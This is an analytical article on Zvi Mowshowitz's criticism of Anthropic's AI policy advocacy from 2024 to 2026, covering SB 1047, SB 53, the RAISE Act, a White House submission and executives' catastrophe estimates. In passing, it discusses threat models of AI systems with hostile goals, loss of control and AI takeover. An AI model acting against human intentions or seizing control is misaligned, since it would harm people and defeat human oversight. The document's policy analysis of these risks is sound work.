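# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of Anthropic's policy advocacy, 2024 to 2026

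## The newsletter, the company and the risk estimates at issue

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter mostly about artificial intelligence. Since 2024 he has used it to judge what the AI company Anthropic asks governments to do. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of frontier models, which are among the most capable models of their time. Laws usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them and by the developer's revenue. Anthropic's leaders say publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. Mowshowitz's recurring complaint, called the mismatch argument here, is that the company's requests are too weak for the risk its leaders say they believe in. He also credits Anthropic with better positions than its rivals.

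### The newsletter

Mowshowitz says he publishes about five posts a week. One is a numbered roundup, with titles such as "AI #165" and "AI #168". It opens with what language models are and are not useful for, then moves on to everyday harms and benefits and the week's new products. It also covers catastrophic risk and the public argument about it. The roundups are long, and the outline of *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, a podcast interview by The Cognitive Revolution, mentions more than 10,000 words a week.

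The other AI posts mostly cover a single subject. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Mowshowitz published three posts about it in *Don't Worry About the Vase*, on the company's safety documentation, the model's capabilities and its possible welfare. He then led that week's roundup with it too. Some of the single-topic posts are about policy. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, for example, discusses when it would be wise to practise pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models so that safety work can keep up.

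Mowshowitz's method is easiest to see in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his reply to *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay on AI's dangers that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in January 2026. He quotes the essay passage by passage and responds to each, including other people's replies along the way. He agrees with Amodei that governments should intervene as surgically as possible, provided the intervention is sufficient, but adds that Anthropic had used this sort of argument against proposals that were already surgical, among them SB 1047, a California AI safety bill of 2024. Overall he calls the essay "a mild positive update on Anthropic", but says that it caricatures people who are more worried than Amodei and fails to call for stronger action. Much of his writing about the company mixes praise and criticism in this way, so quoting only one or the other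 misrepresents his views.

Mowshowitz considers himself a journalist and promises to correct errors, but warns that he works too fast to fact-check everything. He also says that he shortens and tidies quotations, usually without marking the change, so Anthropic's own publications are a better source for its exact words. The newsletter is free, and paying subscribers get nothing extra. He sells consulting by the hour. He has signed confidentiality agreements, but says none of them prevents him from disclosing that it exists.

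YesPress' *Zvi Mowshowitz*, an undated profile, lists more than 33,000 subscribers. Reletter's *Don't Worry About the Vase*, an entry in a newsletter directory, lists 1,146 issues and "hundreds" of paying subscribers. Neither subscriber figure shows how many legislators or AI company staff read him. His standing with specialist interviewers is better documented. Rob Wiblin interviewed him on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and the episode description on fyyd says he had spent as much time tracking AI over the previous two years as "literally anyone in the world". The description is promotional, but the claim fits the volume of what he publishes.

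### The company

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and built its brand on safety, according to CBS News. About 60 research teams there identify threats, build safeguards and study economic effects. The company is also a commercial success. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Amodei as the architect of the most powerful and popular AI system for global business, and also reported his warning of civilisation-level damage. His January essay counts AI companies themselves among the sources of danger.

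This double position gives Anthropic's requests weight with legislators. When it tells them that frontier models need regulation, they know that it has seen test results outsiders have not and that it will have to comply with whatever passes. If Anthropic says that a bill goes too far, opponents can use that against the bill, and the objection is more useful to them because it comes from the company best known for caution.

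Anthropic also donated $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safety regulation and opposes groups funded by OpenAI's investors, according to a Fortune (2025) article updated the following February. The United States had no federal law requiring safety tests at the time, so companies largely set their own limits. Asked by a CBS interviewer who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to make these decisions, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with so few people making them.

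Some critics attack Anthropic from the opposite side to Mowshowitz. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that audits, incident reports and approval before release all favour companies that can afford lawyers and compliance staff, so a leading firm gains by demanding them. He cites David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI and accuses Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The incentive is real, but this theory fits the heavier rules Anthropic asked for in 2026 much better than the company's earlier resistance to SB 1047. It also has no bearing on whether a given rule would be strong enough to prevent a disaster.

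### What the estimates cover

The risk estimate that people most often associate with Anthropic is 25%, which Amodei gave at a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), the interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and instead gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He had been a little more hopeful in July 2023, when Fortune (2023) quoted him putting the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%".

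Amodei's 25% estimate is for things going really badly, which covers more than human extinction. He did not define the phrase on stage, but his January 2026 essay lists what he fears: AI systems with hostile goals of their own, terrorists using AI to kill on a large scale, a dictator or a company using it to seize power, mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth, and the side effects of very rapid change. A lasting worldwide dictatorship would surely count, and most people would still be alive under it. So the 25% is not the chance that everyone dies, even though the interviewer's question invites that reading. The Axios report gives no time limit for the estimate and no assumption about what governments would do in the meantime. The missing assumption about governments matters for policy because a 25% risk with sensible laws in place is more alarming than a 25% risk without them.

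Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), was more specific a year later. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI labs of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the post drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and that people at Anthropic sincerely believe AI could wipe out humanity. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his own estimate of that outcome as ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and was not clearly on track to have one. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he rated the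 risk from existing models as "low" and was concerned about later ones that could improve themselves.

The figure is Hubinger's, not a company position, but he wrote "we" when he said that AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, added that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Fortune (2026) counted two current employees who publicly confirmed parts of Coxon's account. Their posts are good evidence that fear of extinction is common among the company's safety staff, but they provide little support for any particular percentage. Amodei said "We need to slow down" that same month, in the interview published as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

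The two men's estimates are compatible because they cover different outcomes and periods. One person could think that extinction within ten years is 12% likely and that all the really bad outcomes together, over any period, are 25% likely. Hubinger's lower number therefore doesn't show that he is less worried than his boss.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to putting numbers on this risk at all. He writes that journalists and the public hear "10%" from the head of alignment science and take it for an expert estimate, yet nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He is right that the numbers are not measurements. Others suspected marketing, because Hubinger posted weeks before a stock-market listing that Axios thought could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The mismatch argument, however,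 depends only on Anthropic's leaders sincerely believing that the risk is roughly this high, since even 5% would be an extraordinary risk for a company to describe in its own product.

Mowshowitz is more worried than either of them. An undated YesPress profile puts his p(doom) at 60–70%, which is weak sourcing and best taken as a rough guide, but his writing from early 2026 also suggests a high estimate. He and Amodei disagree mostly about what would happen once "powerful AI" exists. Amodei's essay describes it as systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and running in millions of copies. Mowshowitz replies that such systems could obviously take over if they wanted to and probably would in effect even if they did not try. He is less worried than Amodei about timing, giving powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, while Amodei wrote that it could be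 one to two years away.

Part of Mowshowitz's quarrel with Anthropic follows from the gap between their risk estimates. Someone who thinks disaster is more likely than not will think almost any bill that could pass is too weak, and Anthropic can fairly reply that it doesn't consider disaster that likely. That reply doesn't answer the mismatch argument, which starts from Anthropic's own lower estimates.

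### How strong a rule can be

Proposals for regulating frontier models differ considerably in what they would let a government do, and when. Suppose, for example, that a company has trained a model that might be able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

The lightest kind of rule is a transparency requirement, which obliges the company to publish its safety plans, test results or incidents but sets no level of safety that it must reach. The company may release the virus model as long as it is honest about what it did. Such a rule puts pressure on the company through embarrassment and wary customers, and it gives lawmakers information for stricter rules later. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei's January essay, in which he calls transparency legislation "the right place to start".

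Outside audit comes next. Someone other than the developer checks the model or the company's precautions, which makes it harder to get away with a false or careless safety report. How well this works depends heavily on who picks the auditor and how much the auditor may see. One strong form of audit uses an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access inside the company. Even then, unless the law attaches consequences to a bad result, the company can release the virus model the day after the auditor writes a damning report about it.

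Liability makes the company pay if someone uses the model to cause an outbreak. It ranks above audit here because the prospect of ruin changes behaviour and a report may not, though the ranking is debatable. But courts act after the damage, a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Those who worry most about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or very large damage, have therefore cared more about pre-harm enforcement, which is the power to penalise or stop a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm occurs.

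The fullest version of that power is the power to block a release. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for it in June 2026. As The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) summarises the plan, which takes the US aviation regulator as its model, outside testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
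- biological weapons
- loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could then keep a model that failed off the market, and Amodei would limit this power to those four dangers. A licensing regime goes further by prohibiting anyone from releasing a model until an authority or authorised body has found it safe enough. Under either system, the virus model would probably not be released.

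The model would still exist, and thieves could steal it or the company could go on using it internally. Limits on development are meant to address this by restricting which models companies may train or how fast they may improve them. Amadori, who works at the campaign group ControlAI, responded to Amodei's June essay the day it came out, arguing that surviving superintelligence requires restricting development worldwide, which deployment rules do not do. Pacing is also a limit on development, although it would slow progress where ControlAI wants to forbid some of it. In September Amodei proposed that labs in democratic countries coordinate, with government help, to limit the rate of progress. Trent called this "a cartel with a chaplain".

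A rule's strength depends on whom it covers as well as what kind of rule it is. A licensing law might apply to no one if its threshold is very high, and it would burden companies whose models pose little danger if the threshold is very low. Mowshowitz has complained that several model bills set their computing thresholds too low. In the United States, a federal law can also preempt state laws on the same subject, which means it overrides or forbids them. If Congress passed a disclosure rule that cancelled a state's audit law, developers in that state would face weaker rules than before.

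## 2024 and 2025: SB 1047, the White House submission, the moratorium and SB 53

### SB 1047 and the July 2024 letter

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first bill on which Anthropic had to say in detail what it would accept. Mowshowitz noted in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that the bill mattered well beyond the state, because most companies building the largest models are headquartered there. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, and no existing model was that large. Developers had to write a "safety and security protocol", a plan for preventing their models from causing a catastrophe. They also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down.

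The version of SB 1047 before the state Assembly in July 2024 went further. It would have required developers to test enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance, and let the state sue for large penalties before any harm occurred.

In a letter on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill in that form. It promised to support the bill if the committee made all the changes it requested, and said it "may or may not" do so if the committee made only some. Its main objection was to enforcement before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It said its own leaders, including Amodei, had spent months writing the company's safety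 policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. It argued that state officials who had never built a frontier model could easily get the standards wrong, and the whole industry would then be legally bound by their mistakes.

Anthropic wanted to rely on deterrence. A developer would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would have no say over its contents. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only against a company that failed to publish or carry out its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic also wanted to eliminate the Frontier Model Division.

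Mowshowitz responded about a week later in his weekly roundup, writing that Anthropic was effectively proposing a different bill that would require it to do only what it was already doing. He said a company could meet the requirement to publish a plan with a worthless one, and gave the example "lol we're Meta". He argued that liability would not make up for this. Because "you cannot pay anything if you are already dead," it stops working as an incentive for the disasters that matter most.

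Mowshowitz's complaint of a "total lack of pre-harm enforcement" was too sweeping. It overlooks the three exceptions in the letter, which would have let the state sue a company that ignored its own plan. His argument still holds because the state could not have sued a company that wrote a weak plan and followed it, at least until catastrophe was imminent.

He also doubted the liability clause. If courts judged a developer only against its own plan, the bill would weaken existing negligence law, which already requires everyone to take reasonable care. If the plan was one factor among several, the bill would mostly restate that law. The wording in Anthropic's proposed amendment is "a factor", so the second reading is probably right. Mowshowitz added that, according to his sources, Anthropic's actual proposal differed from the letter. He advised readers not to jump to conclusions and called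 what happened next "a key test of Anthropic".

### The August letter and the veto

The committee passed a heavily amended bill on 15 August, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reported. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", and the Frontier Model Division disappeared. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, credited Anthropic with many of the changes. He then checked them against the July letter in *AI #78*:

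| Anthropic's main requests | Outcome, by Mowshowitz's count |
|---|---|
| Narrow pre-harm enforcement | Mostly granted, but the attorney general could still seek a court order |
| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in liability | Granted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing for computing and AI models | Granted |
| Drop identity checks on large buyers of cloud computing | Refused |
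| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Mostly granted |

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic got five of its nine smaller requests, partly got three and failed to get one, a longer deadline for reporting incidents. He thought the new bill had a better ratio of benefits to costs and a better chance of passing, but would do less good than the old one. He said in advance that his opinion of Anthropic would improve if it publicly supported the bill. If it stayed neutral, he would trust it less than if it had never got involved, and if it opposed the bill outright, he would regard its policy staff as opposed to safety.

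On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on Anthropic's behalf that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). He called the new text "halfway" between the original and what Anthropic had asked for. He still disliked the mandatory audits, whose standards a state agency would shape, and the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm had occurred. But he expected the burdens to be manageable if the state was sensible about them.

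The letter's timetable also supports both sides of the later argument. Amodei wrote that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three, once the industry knew what worked. By his own dates, the misuse could come before the rules. But in June 2026, 22 months after the letter, he asked for a power to block releases, so his 2024 case for waiting was not just a way to put off regulation forever.

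People disagreed about whether Anthropic's letter to Newsom supported SB 1047. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) described it as support, and *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, said that Anthropic had "dithered" before coming out in support. But when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published the letter, he said, "This isn't an endorsement". Letters to the governor usually state "Support" or "Oppose" in the subject line, and Anthropic's had neither, so by the legislature's conventions Anthropic did not support the bill. Its reasoning favored signing it, but Newsom could have quoted the letter to justify either decision.

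Mowshowitz accepted Clark's description. In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, published in late August, he wrote that the details of Amodei's letter were compatible with a full endorsement. He disputed "halfway" and estimated that Anthropic had got at least 75% of what it wanted, weighted by importance. He was baffled that a company expecting human-level AI soon should be "terrified of absolutely any form of pre-harm enforcement". That again overstates Anthropic's position, since Amodei had just judged that a bill that kept some such enforcement was probably worth having. But it was fair of Mowshowitz to question waiting for a disaster before stopping an obviously reckless company. He thanked Amodei for the letter but wished for "a version of Anthropic where this letter was instead disappointing".

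Anthropic compares well with OpenAI, Meta and Google, which opposed the bill. Even its lukewarm approval drew hostility. One opponent called for a boycott of Anthropic because of the letter, in a post with more than 600,000 views. But Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, called it a tough decision and still said that California "should probably pass" the bill, which Anthropic could have said too.

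SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the state Senate 32 to 1, according to Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size without considering whether they were used in risky settings. Anthropic had not made that complaint, and its August letter had described the cost threshold as a way of sparing smaller companies. A firmer letter might have made the veto more awkward for Newsom, but there is little reason to think it would have stopped him.

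### The White House submission

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked what the Trump administration should put in a national AI Action Plan. More than 8,000 comments arrived, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #50*. Anthropic sent its own on 6 March, and Anthropic's summary lists six areas:

- government testing of AI models for national security risks
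- tighter export controls on chips
- better security at AI labs
- 50 gigawatts of extra power for AI by 2027
- faster adoption of AI by federal agencies
- better data on AI's economic effects, and preparation for large ones

The summary predicts that "powerful AI" will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, while the submission itself says only that it could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

The submission hardly mentions loss of control. Anthropic (2025) describes the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks, smuggled chips and stolen models, all of which involve people misusing AI or getting hold of it when they shouldn't. It comes closest to discussing loss of control in the last item under lab security, which proposes a government study of what might become necessary "to ensure sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that carry out long tasks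 by themselves. In July 2024 Anthropic had told California that AI systems acting "autonomously in destructive ways" were one of the two catastrophic risks it took very seriously. Its published beliefs had not changed, so the most likely explanation for saying so little about this risk is that it didn't expect this White House to listen.

In *AI #107*, Mowshowitz called the submission a "least you can do" agenda. He wrote that nearly everything in it except the export controls was a "free action" that cost industry nothing and would pay for itself many times over. Anthropic was predicting that AI would transform the world within about two years, yet it did not ask the government to impose even trivial costs on anyone. He still thought the agenda was much better than doing nothing.

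He also wrote that the testing proposals placed no requirement on any private company. That is true of the recommendations, but a few paragraphs earlier Anthropic had said that developers should have to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks. In the same document, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, had become worryingly better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic evidently thought that the government needed to build up its own expertise before it could judge such evidence. Doing that first left little time to pass a law, since powerful AI was perhaps two years away.

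OpenAI's submission made Mowshowitz think better of Anthropic's. In *OpenAI #11*, he wrote that OpenAI wanted the federal government to impose no requirements on AI and to stop the states from imposing any, and that it named SB 1047 as an example of what it wanted protection from. He accused OpenAI of presenting itself as a villain on purpose. In the same post he said he had especially disliked how aggressively Anthropic's submission sidelined existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Google also asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models and for immunity when customers misused its products, and he classed this as "Ordinary Decent Corporate Lobbying".

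He called Anthropic's submission "relatively strong" compared with those two, and described the company as trying to do better than Google "while strategically biting their tongue". He recognised that everyone writing to this administration had to choose between saying what needed saying and getting a hearing, and admitted that his own suggestions had played down existential risk too. So he objected mainly to how much Anthropic had held back, and less to the tactic of holding back.

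Anthropic's restraint may have worked. When the White House published its plan in July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's March submission. But proposals that burden nobody are the easiest to accept, so this doesn't show that bolder ones would have failed. The statement also called for transparency standards for AI development, which had not been among the six areas in Anthropic's March submission. Amodei had begun calling for such standards in June, during a fight over state laws.

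### The proposed ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, and offered no federal rules in their place. This was close to what OpenAI and Google had requested in March. Mowshowitz had described Google's version as "a request for a total free pass".

Amodei criticized the ban in the *New York Times* on 5 June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world fundamentally within two years. He argued that states would lose the power to act and there would be no national policy in their place. He proposed a federal transparency standard instead. It would require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, and what they did in response to the results before releasing a model. On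 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Amodei was now speaking openly, at least on this subject. In March Anthropic had suggested that the government "encourage" companies to share information. Three months later he wanted a law requiring them to do so, and he publicly opposed a measure that House Republicans had just passed. But he was still asking only for disclosure, and he suggested that the federal standard could supersede state laws once Congress adopted it. His willingness to accept preemption in return for disclosure, but not for nothing, came under more pressure in 2026.

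Mowshowitz does not oppose preemption in principle either. During the SB 1047 debate he agreed that a federal law would be best, and wrote that he would be "happily wrong" if Congress replaced the bill with a similar one. He and Amodei differ on what they would accept in exchange for preemption. Amodei's standard lacked SB 1047's audits, its duty of reasonable care and its provision for going to court before a disaster.

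### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and industry experts for recommendations, and Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025. The first version did little more than protect whistleblowers and set up a committee to study a public computing cluster. Mowshowitz wrote in March that the bill was basically "giving up on the dream", but that supporters should take whatever marginal improvements they could get.

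The bill grew considerably over the summer. The final version applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

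The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut it from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also let companies withhold risk assessments of models they use only internally from the public, if they give the state a confidential summary. For the smallest company these duties cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the law depends much more on embarrassment than on fines.

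Anthropic (2025) clearly endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, whereas its position on SB 1047 had been disputed. It said that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement. Newsom signed the bill three weeks later.

SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, strongly resembles the company's own July 2024 proposal. Under both, companies write their own safety plans, and the state punishes them for hiding, breaking or lying about those plans. Anthropic had also asked for the 15-day reporting deadline and the exclusion of contractors in 2024. But SB 53 omits liability for a catastrophe that a bad plan helped to cause, which Anthropic had called "the core of the proposal". Amodei wrote to Newsom in August 2024 that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only "the very soft incentive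 of public disapproval". Anthropic could consistently endorse SB 53 as an incomplete first step, but it had identified the law's main weakness a year before the law passed.

Mowshowitz had already considered almost the same law as SB 53. In his response to the July 2024 letter, he imagined a bill for the 2025 session, which he called SB 2025, and split it into two parts, one on liability and one that only required companies to publish their plans. He wrote that the publication part was "not going to 'get it done'" without enforcement, but that it would be better than nothing. It would give the public some warning and help anyone who later sued. SB 53 is somewhat stronger than the bill he imagined, because it also requires companies to follow what they publish.

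New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Clark said that month that Anthropic had no official position, but he worried that the bill was too broad and that large fines for technical infractions could endanger smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the bill, replied that he had written it to exclude small companies. His argument was stronger, because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training.

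Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Anthropic supported the amended act. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, published in May 2026, treats New York's and California's transparency duties as the same. Without the ban, New York could no longer use the act to stop a company that had honestly published a weak plan. Mowshowitz had found the same gap in Anthropic's proposal for SB 1047.

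## January to June 2026: whether starting with transparency fits the estimates

### The January essay

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026, a month after New York's governor signed the weakened RAISE Act. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Mowshowitz, by contrast, appreciated that Amodei had put the warnings in writing but thought the remedies fell well short of the danger.

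Amodei wanted companies to take voluntary precautions as a matter of course. He thought governments had to act too, but more cautiously, because laws can destroy economic value and bind people who doubt the risk and may turn out to be right. For both loss of control and biological weapons, he proposed starting with transparency laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, then adding tougher, narrowly targeted rules once there was evidence of where the danger lay. He thought there was a "decent chance" that the world would eventually need much stronger action. But he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and saw a way to slow it only slightly.

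Mowshowitz agreed that transparency was "a fine place to start" and asked where Anthropic would go after that. He wrote that the company had been "deeply reluctant even with extremely modest proposals" and worried that this would continue. His main example was SB 1047. He accepted that very costly measures would need better evidence and wider agreement. But he expected it would soon make sense to legally require certain defences in frontier models, and he complained that Amodei did not even discuss building the capacity to slow down later.

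### The mismatch argument

Mowshowitz never sets out the mismatch argument formally. Put together from his posts, it runs as follows:

1. Anthropic's leaders believe that the risk of catastrophe is large.
2. Disclosure laws by themselves remove little of that risk.
3. People who sincerely believed this would ask for stronger laws, or at least say plainly that the world needs them.

Some critics deny that the leaders believe what they say. In June 2026 the writer Cal Newport accused AI companies of "doom trolling". He argued that if they really thought their products might wipe out humanity, the only moral response would be to stop building them and lobby for others to stop. If they didn't think so, he argued, their warnings were a kind of marketing. David Sacks endorsed the argument. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #173*, his roundup for that week, that the marketing theory "never made any sense"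 and that he had overwhelming evidence against it, some of it private. Readers cannot check the private evidence, but the posts by Anthropic's safety staff that September also count as evidence against the theory.

Amodei's own essay has an example of how little disclosure might do. Anthropic runs a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. Some competitors run one too, but others don't, and no law required any of them to keep it. Amodei feared a prisoner's dilemma in which each company saves money by dropping its classifier, whatever the others do. A transparency law might make a company disclose that it had dropped its classifier, but wouldn't stop it from doing so. Amodei also wrote that competition would make it harder for companies to focus on loss of control and that he believed "the only solution is legislation",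 but the legislation he then proposed left each company to choose its own precautions.

Amodei puts the chance of things going really badly at 25%. If a disclosure law removed a tenth of that risk, 22.5% would remain. Nobody has measured how much such a law reduces the risk, so the tenth is made up and may be too low, but even halving the risk would leave 12.5%. Mowshowitz does not make this calculation, and writes only that transparency is useful and "not a solution".

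It is harder to establish what a sincere believer would do. Mowshowitz said of Amodei in January that "what he thinks can be done is not going to get it done." He also objected to Amodei's use of "autonomy risks" instead of "AI takeover" or "everyone dies", which he thought gave people who didn't want to listen an easy excuse not to.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, demands more than Mowshowitz does. He posts on the forum LessWrong as So8res. In November 2026 he argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that whoever takes on building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to "do everything in your power to change the circumstances". In June he had written that Wikipedia tries harder to get $2 from its readers than AI companies try to get the world to stop the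 race. Anthropic could meet much of Mowshowitz's complaint by asking for adequate laws and speaking bluntly, but to satisfy Soares it would have to make ending the race one of its main activities.

### The replies

Amodei's main defence is that good rules need evidence. Anthropic had already argued in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) that safety practices "remain in their early stages". In his June essay, Amodei drew on the company's experience with its own safety policy. If Anthropic committed itself to a fixed list of requirements for future models, he argued, items that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. A legislature may take years to fix that problem in a law, whereas a company can revise its own list.

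This argument is good against detailed technical standards but weaker against a general power to stop a reckless developer, which doesn't depend on a list. Evidence may also come too late. Mowshowitz pointed out that few competent people attempt biological attacks, so each year without a successful attack makes everyone more relaxed, yet the first one could cause a pandemic. He also quoted Harlan Stewart, another critic, who had found a 2023 statement in which Anthropic said that signs of a very dangerous situation might be "sudden and hard to spot", and that it should therefore assume the worst until it had enough evidence to the contrary. In January 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of danger before much stronger action. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since the first was about how to do research and the second about laws that bind everyone. But a company that assumes the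 worst about its own models has some reason to want its competitors to do the same.

Amodei also argued that extreme demands provoke a backlash, and he blamed the backlash after 2023 partly on sensational and "quasi-religious" talk about AI risk. Mowshowitz mainly blamed a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake. He conceded that his own side had made mistakes, including the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which he had criticised at the time. Neither man offers much evidence about what caused the backlash. Anthropic's experience suggests that moderation gives limited protection, since even its lukewarm letter on SB 1047 led to a call for a boycott.

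A better defence is that modest laws make it easier to act quickly later. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic had favoured measures that would give the world more insight and prepare it for "a fast reaction in the future". The made-up calculation can include this effect. Suppose that a strict law would halve whatever risk remained, and that having a disclosure law first raises the chance of getting the strict one in time from 30% to 50%. The average risk is then about 21% without the disclosure law and 17% with it. The disclosure law now lowers the risk by more than four percentage points, compared with two and a half from its direct effect alone. This defence depends on the strict law taking effect before the danger arrives, and in January Amodei thought that powerful AI might be one to two years away.

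The forum post *Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent* quotes a March 2025 guess by another forum writer, Raemon, that Amodei might be holding back larger requests because they would sound too shocking before clearer evidence was available. If so, legislators who hear only the small request may reasonably conclude that Anthropic thinks it is enough. Anthropic could have lobbied for SB 53 and said at every opportunity that the law would not prevent a catastrophe. In January Amodei went some way towards this by saying that tougher rules might follow, but he made them depend on evidence that might not arrive in time.

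Finally, governors veto strong bills, as happened to SB 1047, or weaken them, as happened to RAISE. This strongly supports asking for what can pass, and Mowshowitz says he favours pragmatism in some cases. It is less of an excuse for soft language, because Anthropic doesn't need a governor's approval to say plainly what would be sufficient. So Mowshowitz's argument is weakest as a complaint about which bills Anthropic backed, and stronger as a complaint about how clearly the company said those bills were inadequate.

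### Voluntary commitments and political capital

Between the two essays, Anthropic weakened its voluntary commitments. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, reached version 3.0 on 24 February. In the first of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic's reason was that keeping to that principle blindly while competitors pressed on would not make the world safer. In the second post, he concluded that Anthropic now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". It had promised to make a good argument that each release was safe, but would itself judge whether the argument was good. Anthropic may be right that one company's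 restraint achieves little, which is a reason to want laws that restrain every company. A law that holds developers to their own plans restrains them only as much as those plans do.

Mowshowitz also criticises how Anthropic uses its influence. In January he wrote that the company had spoken up in ways that "burn a bunch of political capital" for little benefit, and had stayed silent when speaking up would have helped a lot and had almost no downside. He gave no examples there, but in June he endorsed one from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Ball said that Anthropic had hired nearly all the main architects of Biden's AI policy early in Trump's second term. He argued that a company that expected powerful AI to arrive under Trump should have tried much harder not to antagonise him. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had sent the wrong partisan signals when it could easily have avoided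 doing so, but he did not consider the administration blameless for its reaction.

Ball and Soares both accuse Anthropic of failing to act on its beliefs. Ball wants more tact in Washington, while Soares thinks officials distrust the company partly because it has been too tactful about the danger. Mowshowitz combines the two positions, which is reasonable because whom a company hires and how frankly it describes the risk of extinction are separate decisions.

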